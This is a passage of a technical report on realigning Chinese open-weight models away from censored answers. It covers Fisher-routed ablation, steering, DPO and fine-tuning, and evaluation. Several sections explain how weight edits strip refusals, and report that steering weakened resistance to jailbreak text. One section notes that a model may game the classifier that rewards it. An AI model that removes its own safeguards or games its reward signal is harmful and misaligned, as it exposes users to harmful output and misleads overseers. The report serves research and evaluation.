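Plain ablation sets *b* = −*v*. Any *b* for which *v*·*b* = −1 also removes the activation's whole component along *v*, and *v*·*b* = −*λ* removes the fraction *λ* of it. If the activation has 4,096 numbers, this condition leaves *b* with 4,095 degrees of freedom, which Snowdon's makers use to put the change where it should disturb the model's other behaviour least.

For this they need to know how sensitive the model is to each number that a component writes. They estimate it with Fisher information:

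*Fᵢ* = average of (∂ log *p* / ∂*zᵢ*)²

Here *zᵢ* is one of the numbers and *p* is the probability of a next word drawn from the model's own predictions. A large *Fᵢ* means that a small change in *zᵢ* changes those predictions a lot. The average covers reference texts on safety, tool use, following instructions, several languages and general ability. Snowdon's makers then add a small amount to every *Fᵢ*, so that values of *Fᵢ* near zero don't produce huge corrections. They divide each entry of *v* by its adjusted *Fᵢ* and rescale the result so that it still removes the chosen fraction.

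In the two-number example, suppose the model is four times as sensitive to the second number as to the first, so that *F* is (1, 4), and ignore the small added amount. Dividing (0.6, 0.8) by *F* gives (0.6, 0.2), and rescaling gives *b* = (−1.15, −0.38). The activation (5, 2) now becomes about (−0.31, 0.23) instead of (2.24, −1.68). Both results have a position of zero along *v*. The new edit moves the activation farther, 5.6 units instead of 4.6, but mostly changes the number the model is less sensitive to. The estimated disturbance, the sum of each *Fᵢ* times the squared change, falls from about 62 to 41.

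Anyone using the method must still choose which layer *v* should come from, which components to edit and how much to remove. Snowdon's makers ran an automated search of 201 trials, in which an optimiser used earlier results to propose each new combination of settings. The starting models are mixtures of experts, meaning each layer contains many sub-networks and uses only a few for any word fragment. According to FriendliAI's copy of the model card, the search could edit individual experts without changing the rest of the layer.

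Each trial received two scores. The misalignment rate is the share of validation prompts on which the edited model fails to respond in line with the desired values. The KL divergence measures how much its other behaviour has moved. For a single next word it is

Σ *p* log(*p*/*q*)

where *p* is the original model's probability for each possible word, *q* is the edited model's, and the sum runs over all the words. If two words were equally likely and the edit makes them 60 and 40 per cent likely, the divergence is 0.02. If it makes them 90 and 10 per cent likely, the divergence is 0.51. Snowdon's makers calculated it over several words of each answer, on a broad set of everyday, safety and ability prompts.

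Chen and colleagues' edit had a KL divergence 51 to 80 per cent lower than plain ablation at any given misalignment rate, with the widest gap at the most ambitious targets. Both methods had 201 trials. This is good evidence for the whole procedure but not for Fisher routing alone, because the search for the plain version tried to limit a narrower kind of drift, measured on only one word per answer and fewer prompts. Chen and colleagues later recalculated the plain version's drift by the broader measure, but did not repeat the search with that measure as its goal. Some of the reduction could therefore come from searching with the broader measure, which an adopter could do without the Fisher method.

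When matched to the small Snowdon model's degree of realignment, plain ablation reduced refusals of unsafe requests from 98.5 per cent to 73.2 per cent, while the finished Snowdon model refused 97.8 per cent. However, the finished model had also been through preference training, so its result cannot be credited to the first stage alone.

### Data, hardware and skill

The table compares what the three methods used in these studies.

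| Method | Prompts for finding the direction | Computing before use | Work at each use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation steering | García-Ferrero and colleagues: 5,209 in the larger collection | Running the model and a judge model | Special software adds the vector |
| Plain ablation | Frank: 48 | Running the model | None, if saved in the weights |
| Fisher-routed ablation | FriendliAI's copy of Snowdon's model card: 7,868 | Running the model, calculating sensitivities, 201 trials | None |

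Finding a direction takes far less computing than training, because the adopter only has to run the model and average the results. But the whole model has to fit in memory. At one byte per parameter, Qwen3-Next-80B takes up about 80 gigabytes, and Qwen3.5-397B, the starting model for the larger Snowdon, takes up about 397. A university department could edit an 8-billion-parameter model on one good graphics card, but would need to rent or borrow a server for Qwen3.5-397B. The Fisher estimate needs even more memory, because the software has to work backwards through the model to calculate how each parameter affects the output.

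Generating and judging answers can take more computing than finding the direction. Generating five answers to each of 5,209 prompts makes 26,045 answers. Snowdon's validation set has 207 prompts, so if every trial used the whole set, the search produced 41,607 answers.

One programmer who can record and change activations can do the basic work, and Frank wrote his study alone. Knowledge of the topic is harder to find, and the choice of prompts depends on it. Someone also has to choose between edits that do well on different measures, as the Qwen3-Next results show. It takes judgment, not a formula, to decide how many points in engineering to give up for a more candid answer about Tibet.

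Steering also has different running costs, which come mainly from operating the software. Every server has to apply the vector at the right layers, and someone has to check that it still works after each software update. The extra arithmetic is trivial. Steering Qwen3-8B takes 4,096 additions per steered layer for each word fragment, compared with about 8 billion multiplications for the model itself. An adopter who rents access from an inference provider usually can't apply a vector, because the provider controls the software. People who download the original weights don't get the new behaviour unless they also install the vector and the code that applies it.

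An edit saved in the weights avoids all this. According to FriendliAI's copy of the card, Snowdon's edit adds no parameters and no delay, and servers need no changes. The adopter pays for the search once, and anyone can use the result. That is a strong reason for a public body to prefer a weight edit if it wants many newspapers, schools and ministries to use the same realigned model. Steering suits an adopter who is still experimenting, or who wants different behaviour for different users, because it can be switched off at any time. A weight edit applies to every question, and changing it means distributing a new copy of the model.

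### Facts that steering did not recover

García-Ferrero and colleagues measured whether the model stopped refusing, not whether its new answers were true. They acknowledge that steering can only bring out knowledge the model already has. Steering may fail to bring out even that knowledge, according to Sanchez (2026) in *Correcting Suppressed Log-Probabilities in Language Models with Post-Transformer Adapters*.

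Sanchez tested steering on five facts related to security, on subjects such as terrorism detection, content moderation and financial fraud. Steering counted as a success if Qwen3-4B-Base gave the true statement a higher probability than any of the false alternatives. He tried vectors at five layers and six strengths, and none of the 30 combinations corrected any of the facts. A small trained add-on, which adjusts the final activation before the model turns it into word probabilities, corrected all five. Sanchez concludes that the censorship is too entangled with other things for a single direction to separate it.

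That conclusion goes beyond the evidence. Qwen3-4B-Base had not been through post-training, so the low probabilities may come from the pre-training text rather than later suppression. A larger, post-trained Qwen3 model answered all five questions in English without refusing. The test also adds up the log-probabilities of all the words in a statement, which penalises longer statements whether or not they are true. And the add-on succeeded on the same five facts that Sanchez had trained it on. On a separate set of 31 facts about subjects such as Tiananmen and Xinjiang, the add-ons learned all 15 training facts but got only 11 to 39 per cent of the other 16 right, depending on model size and add-on design. Without any add-on, the rate was 6.5 per cent.

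Still, the failure fits other results on Qwen3. Casademunt and colleagues tried to steer it towards honesty with two vectors, one from a single pair of contrasting prompts and one from the data used for their activation probes, but neither removed its falsehoods entirely. Frank's edited Qwen3-8B answered the questions but made up the events. A plausible reason is that a single vector pushes every answer in the same direction. That can be enough to get a model to answer instead of declining, but getting it to choose a true sentence over a false one on the same subject, in the same tone, may need a different push for each fact.

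An edit will therefore probably work better on refusals than on false or slanted answers. It may not achieve much on its own with the newer Qwen models, which seldom refuse Frank's questions but answer them with the party's framing. Snowdon's makers targeted denial of facts and stock replies as well as refusals, but they followed the edit with preference training to address what it had missed.

*Steering Language Models with Weight Arithmetic* describes a method that falls between editing and training. It fine-tunes two small variants of a model, one to show a behaviour and one to show its opposite, and subtracts one set of weight changes from the other. Adding the difference to the original model's weights, or subtracting it from them, shifts the model toward one behaviour or the other. Before general ability suffered, this often carried over to new situations better than activation steering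 did. However, the adopter needs example answers for both variants, which the other edits don't require.

### Side effects on safety and judgement

Models refuse political questions and dangerous requests in similar words, and an edit that doesn't separate the two kinds of refusal will weaken both. Frank measured how closely the internal directions for the two kinds align, using a cosine that is 0 when they are at right angles and 1 when they are the same. Models from three developers had values of about 0.05, but in the early layers of a model from a fourth the value was 0.93. All of these models were small, so size alone can't determine whether an edit is safe. An adopter can calculate the cosine before editing anything, which makes it an easy way to rule out a risky starting model.

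However, neither a low cosine nor a good score on a list of harmful requests guarantees that steering has left a model's other behaviour intact. In *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, Goyal and Daumé distinguish three things that steering should preserve: general ability, closely related behaviour such as refusing harmful requests, and that related behaviour when someone tries to get round it. They steered four models with up to 8 billion parameters to stop refusing harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to make a realistic prop knife for a play. For the simplest vector, they used 256 training examples, including refusals they wanted to keep.

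On direct harmful requests, the safety score of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model fell only from 0.97 to 0.93. When the same requests were preceded by text designed to defeat the model's safeguards, the score fell from 0.55 to 0.27. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model showed the same pattern, falling from 0.88 to 0.86 on direct requests and from 0.60 to 0.44 with the added text. The 99 per cent that García-Ferrero and colleagues report for Qwen3-Next-80B comes from direct requests, so it doesn't show how the steered model would respond to a determined attacker.

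The damage may be avoidable. Li and Kasneci (2026), in *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?*, steered three models on traits unrelated to refusal, such as power-seeking and self-awareness. In Qwen2.5-14B, steering raised the average success rate of attacks on the model's safeguards from 9.0 to 26.8 per cent. Subtracting the known refusal direction from the steering vector lowered the rate only to 18.8 per cent, which suggests that safety depends on more than that direction.

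Li and Kasneci then used an optimiser to find the harmful part of the vector. It looks for a direction *r* such that the vector without its part along *r*,

*v** = *v* − (*r*·*v*)*r*

keeps the model's refusals of harmful prompts. Two conditions limit the search: the new vector must still have nearly the same effect on the intended trait, and it must not make the model refuse more harmless questions. The corrected vector reduced the success rate of attacks on Qwen2.5-14B to 7.5 per cent, slightly below that of the unsteered model. On a Llama model the rate went from 1.5 to 12.5 per cent with steering and back to 2.3 per cent with the correction. The optimiser adjusts one direction and leaves the model's weights alone, so the correction costs little compared with training. But Li and Kasneci did not try it on political refusals. When the behaviour to remove is itself a kind of refusal, the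 part that harms safety may be harder to separate from the part that does the work.

Edits can also change behaviour unrelated to refusing. *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel* (Fafuła, 2026) compared two models, from Google's Gemma and Alibaba's Qwen families, with copies from which someone else had removed refusals by ablation. Each model received the same briefings on 60 companies listed in Warsaw and was asked whether each share would rise or fall the following week. Over 18 weeks, with five answers to each question, the four models made 21,600 predictions. The original models never refused the task, yet the edited Gemma predicted a rise 12.2 percentage points more often than the original, and the edited Qwen 7.4 points more often. None of the four models had any real skill at predicting prices.

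The edits unpredictably changed how confident the models sounded. The edited Gemma's stated confidence was slightly lower and the edited Qwen's was clearly higher, while the answers from both contained fewer words that express uncertainty. A newspaper or finance ministry that uses an edited model for analysis could get more optimistic answers without noticing, since they would look normal.

These copies had lost their refusals in general, so an edit aimed only at political topics might do less unintended damage. Fafuła's result is still a reason to measure drift on a wide range of tasks during the search, as Snowdon's makers did. The edited Gemma also came with an outdated prompt template that garbled his instructions, so he discarded that run and repeated it with the original template. Anyone who downloads somebody else's edited model should compare such files with the original's before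 attributing a change in behaviour to the edit.

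## Retraining a model on new examples

Further training gives a model examples of good answers. The adopter collects prompts, obtains a suitable answer to each, and adjusts the weights until the model tends to write similar answers. An edited model may answer a question about Tiananmen, but the edit doesn't show it what a good answer looks like. Training can correct false and slanted answers as well as refusals, as long as someone can supply better answers.

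### Supervised fine-tuning

Suppose a user asks a model what happened in Beijing on 4 June 1989. The model replies that the government took firm measures to restore order and that China has been stable ever since. An expert writes a better answer, explaining that soldiers shot and killed protesters, that the government has never published a full account, and that estimates of the deaths range from hundreds to thousands.

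Supervised fine-tuning uses only the expert's answer. The training software applies the same penalty as in pre-training, −log *p*, to each word fragment in that answer. If the model gives "killed" a probability of 0.02, the penalty is 3.9. The software then calculates how a small change in each weight would affect the total penalty, and shifts the weights slightly in the direction that lowers it. The next time, the model might give "killed" a probability of 0.03, which lowers the penalty to 3.5. One pass through the whole set of examples is called an epoch.

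The penalty covers every fragment, so the model also learns the length, tone and layout of the expert's answers. If every example answers a political question in four formal paragraphs, the model may start to answer cooking questions the same way. Training never uses the answer that the model should stop giving. That answer becomes less likely only because the expert's answer becomes more likely and the probabilities of all possible answers have to add up to one.

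### DPO and a worked preference pair

DPO uses both answers to the question about 1989. The expert's is the preferred one and the model's original reply is the rejected one. The software keeps a copy of the starting model and measures how far training has changed the probability of each answer relative to that copy. The margin *m* is the difference between the two changes:

*m* = [log *π*(preferred) − log *π*₀(preferred)] − [log *π*(rejected) − log *π*₀(rejected)]

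Here *π* is the probability that the model in training gives to a whole answer, and *π*₀ is the probability that the starting model gives to it. Training reduces the loss

−log *σ*(*βm*), where *σ*(*x*) = 1 / (1 + *e*⁻ˣ)

Suppose the starting model's log-probability is −60 for the expert's answer and −40 for its own. Before training, neither value has changed, so *m* is 0 and the loss is 0.69. After some training, the values are −56 and −43. The expert's answer has gained 4 and the model's own has lost 3, so *m* is 7. With *β* set to 0.1, the loss is 0.40. As *m* grows, the pair has less effect on the weights. A larger *β* makes that effect fade sooner, which keeps the model closer to its starting point.

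In this example, the rejected answer began 485 million times as likely as the expert's and is still about 440,000 times as likely. DPO rewards movement from the model's starting point, wherever that was. This may partly explain why Bhatia and colleagues could move their models only some of the way towards a stance on immigration that the models rarely expressed.

The loss can also fall while the expert's answer becomes less likely. If the two log-probabilities fall to −62 and −50, *m* is −2 + 10 = 8, which gives a lower loss than 7. Adding some of the supervised fine-tuning penalty on the expert's answer counteracts this.

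### When LoRA is enough

Both methods can update all the weights or use LoRA. LoRA leaves a weight matrix *W* as it is and learns a correction, the product of two thin matrices:

*W*′ = *W* + *BA*

If *W* has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. If *B* has 16 columns and *A* has 16 rows, the software trains only 131,072 numbers, less than 1 per cent as many. The correction can change the layer's output along only 16 directions. An ablation edit is the same kind of correction with a single direction. Chen and colleagues stored Snowdon's trial edits as LoRA corrections during their search.

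LoRA is probably enough when the model already has the facts and training only has to change which answer it gives, but it seems less suitable for teaching a large body of new material. For the Thomson models, Chen and colleagues continued pre-training on 200 billion word fragments, roughly one third from proprietary documents such as news and case law, one third from synthetic text based on those documents, and one third from general text to limit forgetting. They tried LoRA, smaller training steps and shorter runs. Each protected the model's general ability but reduced what it learned about the new subjects by a similar amount.

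Chen and colleagues got better results from heavy training of all the weights when they then averaged the retrained model with the earlier one, giving the earlier one more influence. This restored most of the lost ability and kept much of the new knowledge. They taught law and news, not political values, so their result is more relevant to an adopter whose starting model lacks the facts than to one whose model suppresses them. No comparison of LoRA and full training on political slant settles the question directly.

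### R1 1776 and its Chinese-language maths

Perplexity published R1 1776 early in 2025. It used its experts' list of about 300 topics to build a multilingual classifier, which selected 40,000 prompts. The Decoder's *Perplexity AI removes Chinese censorship from Deepseek R1* says these were user prompts that had triggered censored answers, but *DeepSeek-R1 Uncensored* says only that the classifier had marked them as sensitive. If the classifier was the only test, some of the prompts needed no correction, since R1 does answer some sensitive questions. A search company already has real questions in many languages, which a newspaper or a ministry would have to collect or invent.

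Perplexity then fine-tuned R1 on pairs of questions and curated answers. R1 writes out its reasoning before it answers, so a complete example needs both the reasoning and a conclusion. According to The Decoder, Perplexity considered finding accurate, well-reasoned answers one of its biggest challenges and did not disclose exactly where it got them.

Perplexity tested R1 1776 on several mathematics and reasoning benchmarks and concluded that the training had not affected R1's core reasoning. Microsoft later found an exception on a set of school mathematics problems, with 250 in each language. R1 1776 solved 21 fewer than R1 in Chinese (79.6 per cent against 88.0 per cent), but only one fewer in English.

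The cause is unclear, but training may have disturbed the model's Chinese more than its English because many of the training examples were in Chinese and about politics. Microsoft ran about 20 tests of ability, so one could show a drop by chance, but this drop was much larger than the others in general knowledge and mathematics. In any case, an adopter should repeat its tests of ability in every language in its training examples.

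### Microsoft's MAI-DS-R1

Microsoft released its own version of R1 in April 2025. It used about 460,000 training examples, more than ten times as many as Perplexity had prompts. According to Microsoft's *MAI-DS-R1* card on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, 110,000 of the examples came from Tulu 3, a public training set, and dealt with safety and with requests a model should decline. Microsoft developed the other 350,000 or so itself, in several languages, on topics where people had reported bias. Microsoft says it finished collecting data and started training in March 2025, so the work took at most three months from R1's release.

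A second version of the card, Microsoft's *MAI-DS-R1* page on its Azure cloud service, adds that DeepSeek's R1 generated the reasoning and the final answers for both sets. Microsoft does not explain there how it got usable answers on censored topics from the model it was trying to correct. It may have sampled several answers and kept the good ones, or changed the instructions it gave R1. Either would fit the evidence from Qwen3 that such models often contain facts they usually leave out of their answers.

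To test the result, Microsoft wrote 3,300 prompts on blocked topics in 11 languages. The results table on the Azure page indicates that MAI-DS-R1 answered 99.3 per cent of them. It lists the figure under "% uncensored", which Microsoft defines as the proportion of censored samples that the model successfully uncensored. Both versions of the card also say that the model "blocked 99.3% of samples", which is confusing because, read literally, it would mean that realignment had made R1 far more restrictive.

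| Microsoft's test | DeepSeek R1 | R1 1776 | MAI-DS-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts on blocked topics answered (%) | 30.7 | 99.1 | 99.3 |
| Relevance of the answers (0 to 4) | 1.68 | 2.76 | 3.62 |
| School mathematics in Chinese (%) | 88.0 | 79.6 | 90.0 |
| School mathematics in English (%) | 97.2 | 96.8 | 97.6 |
| Harmful requests that succeeded (%) | 44.1 | 48.1 | 20.9 |

The two realigned models answer almost the same share of the prompts, but MAI-DS-R1's answers are much more relevant. Relevance is a weak standard, though, because an answer can address the question and still be slanted or wrong.

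The last row of the table comes from 320 requests in HarmBench, a standard safety test. R1 was fairly unsafe, complying with 44.1 per cent of them, and R1 1776 complied slightly more often. MAI-DS-R1 complied with less than half as many as R1 while answering nearly all the political questions, so the same round of training can make a model more open on one subject and stricter on another. The 110,000 safety examples probably made it stricter, though Microsoft did not publish a version trained without them. All these figures come from Microsoft, which was comparing its model with a competitor's on tests it had partly written.

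### Snowdon's second stage

After editing Snowdon's weights, its developers trained it with DPO on the expert and synthetic pairs they had based on the Public AI Constitution, a second stage they call Constitutional DPO. Chen and colleagues had the experts ask about medicine, law and coding as well as disputed politics, which may have helped keep the model's behaviour on ordinary subjects stable.

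Accounts differ on where the rejected answers came from. Chen and colleagues report taking them from an early experimental model for the experts' pairs and from the unedited starting model for the synthetic ones. According to FriendliAI's copy of the model card, they all came from an early edited version. The choice matters to anyone copying the method because the unedited model's answers include many refusals that the edit already prevents, so training against them would partly repeat the first stage. An edited model's answers contain the faults that remain after that stage.

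Training lasted one epoch, with very small steps. Chen and colleagues used a version of DPO that divides the change in each answer's log-probability by the number of fragments in the answer, so that long answers don't dominate. If the expert's answer about 1989 has 40 fragments and the rejected one has 30, the margin of 7 becomes 4/40 + 3/30 = 0.2. Such small margins need a larger *β*, so they tried 5 and 10. They also tried two step sizes, two weights for an added supervised fine-tuning penalty, two forms of the loss and two mixtures of data. A full grid of these settings has 32 combinations for each edited model. They chose the settings with the highest realignment score among those that kept the model's general ability. According to FriendliAI's copy of the card, they also avoided overshoot, which presumably means training a model past balance into the opposite slant.

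### Why DPO may cause less forgetting

The main argument for DPO over supervised fine-tuning is that DPO does less damage to the model's existing abilities. Chen and colleagues make this argument about Thomson's later training, but it also applies to Snowdon. They found that simple supervised fine-tuning quickly reduced general ability, even when they mixed in ordinary examples. The Thomson Reuters–Imperial Frontier AI Research Lab reports a similar result from *CapTrack* (Thede, Winzeck and colleagues, 2026), which examined seven Llama, Qwen and Gemma models trained on legal and medical material. Instruction fine-tuning changed the models' behaviour most, while preference optimisation changed it less and sometimes recovered part of a lost ability.

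The form of the loss suggests why. When an expert changes one sentence in a model's answer, the original and edited answers share most of their text. DPO raises the probability of the shared text in one answer and lowers it in the other, so much of the effect cancels, and training concentrates on the changed sentence. Supervised fine-tuning on an answer written by someone else trains the model to produce every word of it.

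A direct comparison also supports DPO on effectiveness. In *Group Alignment-Induced Sycophancy* (2026), researchers trained several models to match the views of particular groups, using the same pairs and budget for both methods. DPO produced the larger gain in 83 per cent of 52 comparisons. It also changed the models' style less, for example in how readily they validated users' statements. Bhatia and colleagues saw smaller effects from DPO because the paired answers in the popular datasets they used seldom differed in stance.

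DPO can still weaken some of a model's abilities. Thomson's first round of DPO raised scores for safety and values by 4.5 per cent and for multilingual work by 9.1 per cent, but lowered scores for writing by 3.3 per cent and for coding by 2.9 per cent. Snowdon's developers also did not avoid supervised fine-tuning altogether, because every setting they tried included its penalty.

### Whether realigning is harder than misaligning

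Further training can weaken a model's good behaviour as well as its bad behaviour. In *The Art of (Mis)alignment*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) weakened the safety training of four small open-weight models, then tried to restore it in two of them, comparing six fine-tuning methods. Restoring safety was harder than weakening it. The repair was often only partial and usually slightly reduced the models' general ability.

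DPO restored safety best overall but also reduced general ability most, mainly in a Llama model. Some kinds of further safety training made a Gemma model less safe, even though it had resisted most of the attempts to weaken it, so an adopter should not assume that extra safety training is harmless for a model that already behaves well. Zhang and colleagues also alternated between weakening and restoring one model's safety for five rounds. Its general ability declined modestly, and the later rounds restored safety less successfully than the earlier ones.

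They trace the difference to the data. A model's refusals resemble each other, so training can suppress them by targeting a consistent pattern. Good behaviour takes many forms, and the preferred answer in a safety dataset may be only somewhat better than the rejected one. Methods that imitate examples word for word tend to pick up their surface wording, whereas DPO learns from comparing preferred and rejected answers. The dataset that covered more kinds of harm also gave better repairs.

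These experiments were about dangerous requests, but political realignment probably involves both kinds of task. Getting a model to stop declining questions about Tibet means removing a uniform habit, which an edit can often do. Getting it to write accurate and balanced accounts of several hundred subjects is closer to restoring good behaviour. This would explain why the two realigned versions of R1 answer nearly the same share of prompts but differ so much on relevance.

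### How many examples a value needs

Perplexity and Microsoft built their datasets around topics. An adopter who wants a model to follow a constitution also has to train general values such as honesty or impartiality. *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations* (Liu, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) gives an idea of the scale of that work. The researchers took 66 values from Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models and trained a separate version of each starting model on each value. For supervised fine-tuning, they generated 5,000 synthetic prompts per value, or 330,000 in all, then generated answers meant to follow the value and discarded those that did not.

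For DPO, they searched six public preference datasets for pairs in which one answer clearly followed the value better than the other. They assembled 4,000 pairs for each of 49 values but dropped the other 17 because the datasets contained too few suitable pairs. An adopter that prioritizes one of those 17 values would need to write its own pairs.

Both methods consistently moved the models towards the intended value. But Liu and colleagues chose to use 5,000 prompts and 4,000 pairs without establishing that these were the minimum needed. They also started from models without finished post-training, which have fewer established behaviours to change than a released chat model. Someone realigning a released model may need more examples, or fewer if an edit has already moved it partway towards the intended value.

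Training a model on one value also changes others. Liu and colleagues measure each change as the share of the remaining gap that training closes. If a model acts on a value in 60 per cent of test cases before training and 80 per cent afterwards, training has closed half the gap to 100 per cent. Similarity between the values' descriptions barely predicted these side effects, with a correlation of only 0.05. Similarity between the models' activations when applying the values was a better but still modest predictor, with a correlation of up to 0.45. Liu and colleagues also cite earlier work in which training a model to be more empathetic made it more likely to promote conspiracy theories. Adding up the examples needed for each value separately is therefore a poor way to plan a dataset.

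### Training only where the model fails

Eric Hartford's ReAligned models, published with the American company Lazarus AI, show how an adopter can reduce the number of training examples. According to the *ReAligned-Qwen3.5-2B* model card, Hartford generated varied prompts from a large list of sensitive topics. He put these to Alibaba's Qwen3.5 and used a classifier to score each answer as either biased towards the Chinese state's account or internationally contextualised. He then discarded every prompt that Qwen3.5 already answered acceptably. Training only on the remaining prompts avoids paying for answers that would change nothing, and should disturb the model less.

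Training began with supervised fine-tuning on these prompts, followed by a form of reinforcement learning called GRPO. In GRPO, the model writes several answers to the same prompt, software scores them, and training makes the answers that score above the group's average more likely. Nobody has to write example answers at this stage. The score combined the classifier's output with rewards for coherent writing and for refusing harmful non-political requests, and a penalty for formulaic prose. All the training used LoRA.

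Lazarus-Ai reports that the share of biased answers on its own benchmark fell from 84.2 per cent to 4.1 per cent. The same classifier selected the training prompts and rewarded the answers, so the model may have learned to satisfy the classifier without improving its answers. Lazarus-Ai warns of this and recommends additional human evaluation. It also acknowledges that the model may overcorrect towards Western institutional framing.

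The classifier is a Llama model with 1 billion parameters, trained on about 1.5 million examples. Using it moves much of the data work from writing answers to labelling them. Because it can score answers from any starting model, Hartford can reuse it and the list of topics for the newer Qwen, DeepSeek and Kimi models he was already working on. Anyone concerned with another country's politics would have to build both again, since this classifier detects only bias related to China.

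### Reusing old pairs when the policy changes

The target policy can change as well as the starting model. For example, an adopter might amend its constitution, or a new law might require different treatment of some subject. *The Realignment Problem* introduces TRACE, a method for updating a model without paying people to label the data again. A stronger model checks each existing preference pair against the new policy. If the policy now favours the answer that used to be rejected, TRACE swaps the two. If the policy rules out one answer but the other isn't right either, training makes the ruled-out answer less likely. TRACE leaves pairs that still fit the policy unchanged.

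Suppose an adopter's first policy favored a short statement that governments disagree about Taiwan over an answer that set out each side's legal case. If the new policy calls for the legal arguments, TRACE can swap the preferred and rejected answers at almost no cost. It then estimates which pairs would most affect the model's adherence to the new policy and concentrates the training on those. The researchers tested it on three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using synthetic benchmarks and a public safety dataset, and found no loss of general ability.

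TRACE only helps someone who has the old pairs. A newspaper that downloads Qwen does not have Alibaba's, so its first realignment still needs new data, though TRACE could make later revisions cheaper. TRACE also cannot supply an answer that isn't already in an old pair. Because a model replaces the human annotators, any slant in how that model judges the new policy passes into the training.

### Why good answers are the hard part

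A model can generate thousands of prompts about arrested journalists in an afternoon, but answering them requires an expert who knows which arrests are documented, which claims are disputed and what a government has said in its defence. If an expert spends 15 minutes on each answer, 40,000 answers take 10,000 hours, or about six years of one person's work. For a reasoning model, the expert also has to check that the written reasoning leads to the conclusion.

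Models can draft the answers, as they did for Microsoft and Snowdon, and a judge model can discard the evasive or outdated ones. But a direct, up-to-date answer can still be wrong, and only someone who knows the subject will notice. The retrained model can also pick up the values of the models that wrote the drafts.

Trusted documents can replace some of the experts' work. For Thomson's training on professional subjects, Chen and colleagues had a model write questions that particular documents answer. The model in training then reasoned about each question without seeing the document, while a second model that could read it gave one hint at a time, telling the first to carry on, add a missing point, correct an error or stop. The finished reasoning is in the trained model's own style but agrees with an expert source, and nobody has to write the answers. A newspaper or human rights organisation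 could use its archive in the same way. Chen and colleagues did not try this on contested politics, where the model would learn the archive's slant along with its facts.

Every part of this is harder in smaller languages. The adopter needs experts who know both the subject and the language, and a judge model that can read the language well enough to detect a slant. There may also be few sources to check answers against. Microsoft tested MAI-DS-R1 in 11 languages, with about 300 prompts per language if divided evenly, but expects the model to perform best in English and Chinese.

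Translating good English answers saves time, but the translator has to choose between names and terms that often imply a position, such as "Persian Gulf" and "Arabian Gulf". English answers also reflect the questions that English speakers ask. A Kazakh newspaper might care most about how a model describes the treatment of ethnic Kazakhs in Xinjiang, but a list of questions compiled in London or San Francisco could easily give that subject a single line.

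Training only in English is also risky, because a model can behave well in one language but not in another, as GLM-Z1 did in Frank's tests. The adopter needs at least enough examples in its own language to check whether the English training carried over, and local experts to write better answers where it did not.

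## Checking what changed and what was damaged

A realigned model needs six checks before anyone relies on it. The adopter first tests the target behaviour on questions that weren't used in the realignment, repeats the test in every language its users write in, and checks the answers for accuracy. It then checks for damage to general ability, refusals of dangerous requests, and ordinary work such as coding. This order saves effort because a model that still censors unseen questions isn't worth testing for damage. The adopter also has to run every test on the starting model under the same settings, because the realigned model's score alone doesn't show what realignment changed.

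### Unseen questions

A realigned model scores better on questions used during realignment than on new ones. Snowdon's makers used 207 validation prompts to compare 201 versions of their edit. If every version really left 10 per cent of answers misaligned, chance would typically move the rate measured on 207 prompts by about 2 percentage points. If those chance errors were independent across versions, the best of the 201 would appear to leave only about 4 per cent of answers misaligned. According to FriendliAI's copy of the model card, all the final results come from test prompts that the makers kept out of the search.

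Featherless AI's *Snowdon1.1 Small* reports that the small Snowdon model scored 93.0 on Perspective Bench, where 100 is the best score, and that its starting model, Qwen3.6-35B, scored 16.0. The Thomson Reuters–Imperial Frontier AI Research Lab reports a gain of about 75 points for both the small and the large model. But Snowdon's makers also built Perspective Bench, so the same idea of balance shaped the training examples and the test, and using new prompts doesn't change that.

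Gains were smaller on a second test, in which Chen and colleagues scored political neutrality separately. The small model rose from 78.5 to 91.5 and the large one from 51.5 to 85.3. Google's Gemma 4 31B also scored 91.5, without any realignment. Qwen3.6-35B does very badly on one test and passably on the other, so the 75 points depend heavily on how Perspective Bench converts answers into a score. The second test isn't independent either, since Thomson Reuters is a partner in the lab that made Snowdon.

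In October 2026 the company Interpretic AI released a modified version of Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B, which it had tested on Pan and Xu's 145 questions about Chinese politics. According to *Measurements of censorship and code security gaps in China's open-weight Qwen models* (2026), a judge model rated 98 of the original model's answers to the 113 sensitive questions as censored (86.7 per cent), compared with 4 of the modified model's answers (3.5 per cent). Interpretic's use of other people's questions is a point in its favour. But the questions are public, and the company describes its method only as a "targeted weight edit", with no paper or code, so outsiders can't tell whether it also used the questions to develop the edit. It also doesn't name the judge model or say whether people checked the ratings.

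### Other languages

Interpretic tested its model only in Chinese. Less than a week later, the AI company Nous Research released Arete-27B, which it had trained from the same starting model and tested only in English. The company's *Introducing Arete-27B* (2026) describes a test of 803 prompts in seven categories of values. The share of answers that adopted the Chinese government's position fell from 22 per cent to 0.9 per cent, according to *Arete-27B* (2026), a Korean summary of the release.

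The original Qwen3.8-27B fails 87 per cent of the time in one company's test and 22 per cent in the other's. The tests differ in language, questions and definition of failure, and nobody can say how much each difference contributes to the gap. Neither company has shown that its repair works in the language of the other's test.

Vals AI, a company that benchmarks models, compared languages directly by giving Chinese, American and other models hundreds of politically sensitive questions about China in English, Russian, Spanish, and both Simplified and Traditional Chinese (Ozerov, 2026, *How pro-China are Chinese models?*). The questions covered facts, opinions and judgements about what ought to happen. Scores run from −1 for the answers least favourable to China's government to +1 for the most favourable, with 0 for a mixed answer.

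For most models, including American ones, questions in Simplified Chinese produced more favourable answers than questions in English, Russian or Spanish, though the differences were much larger in the Chinese models. Simplified characters, which mainland China uses, also produced slightly more favourable answers than the Traditional characters used mainly in Hong Kong and Taiwan. A newspaper in Taipei should therefore run its own test in Traditional characters, even if someone has already tested the model in Chinese.

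Waight and colleagues found a similar pattern across countries, with models more favourable to governments when answering in the languages of countries with less media freedom. That result is a correlation, but the method is useful to an adopter because nobody has to write a correct answer first. In the version that *Model Audit* describes, a model answers the same prompt in Chinese and in English. Software translates each answer into the other language, and six judge models pick which answer reflects better on a given country or institution. The order of the answers varies. If language makes no difference, the judges should pick each language's answer about half the time. A model with the same slant in both languages would also pass, so this test can only supplement the others.

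### Deployment context and the form of the question

Ozerov suspected that models infer from the user's language how they are expected to answer. To test this, he added an instruction saying that the model was working inside a company in the United States, mainland China, Russia, Taiwan or an unspecified place. Models told they were in the United States generally gave answers less favourable to China's government, and some models gave more favourable answers when told they were in mainland China.

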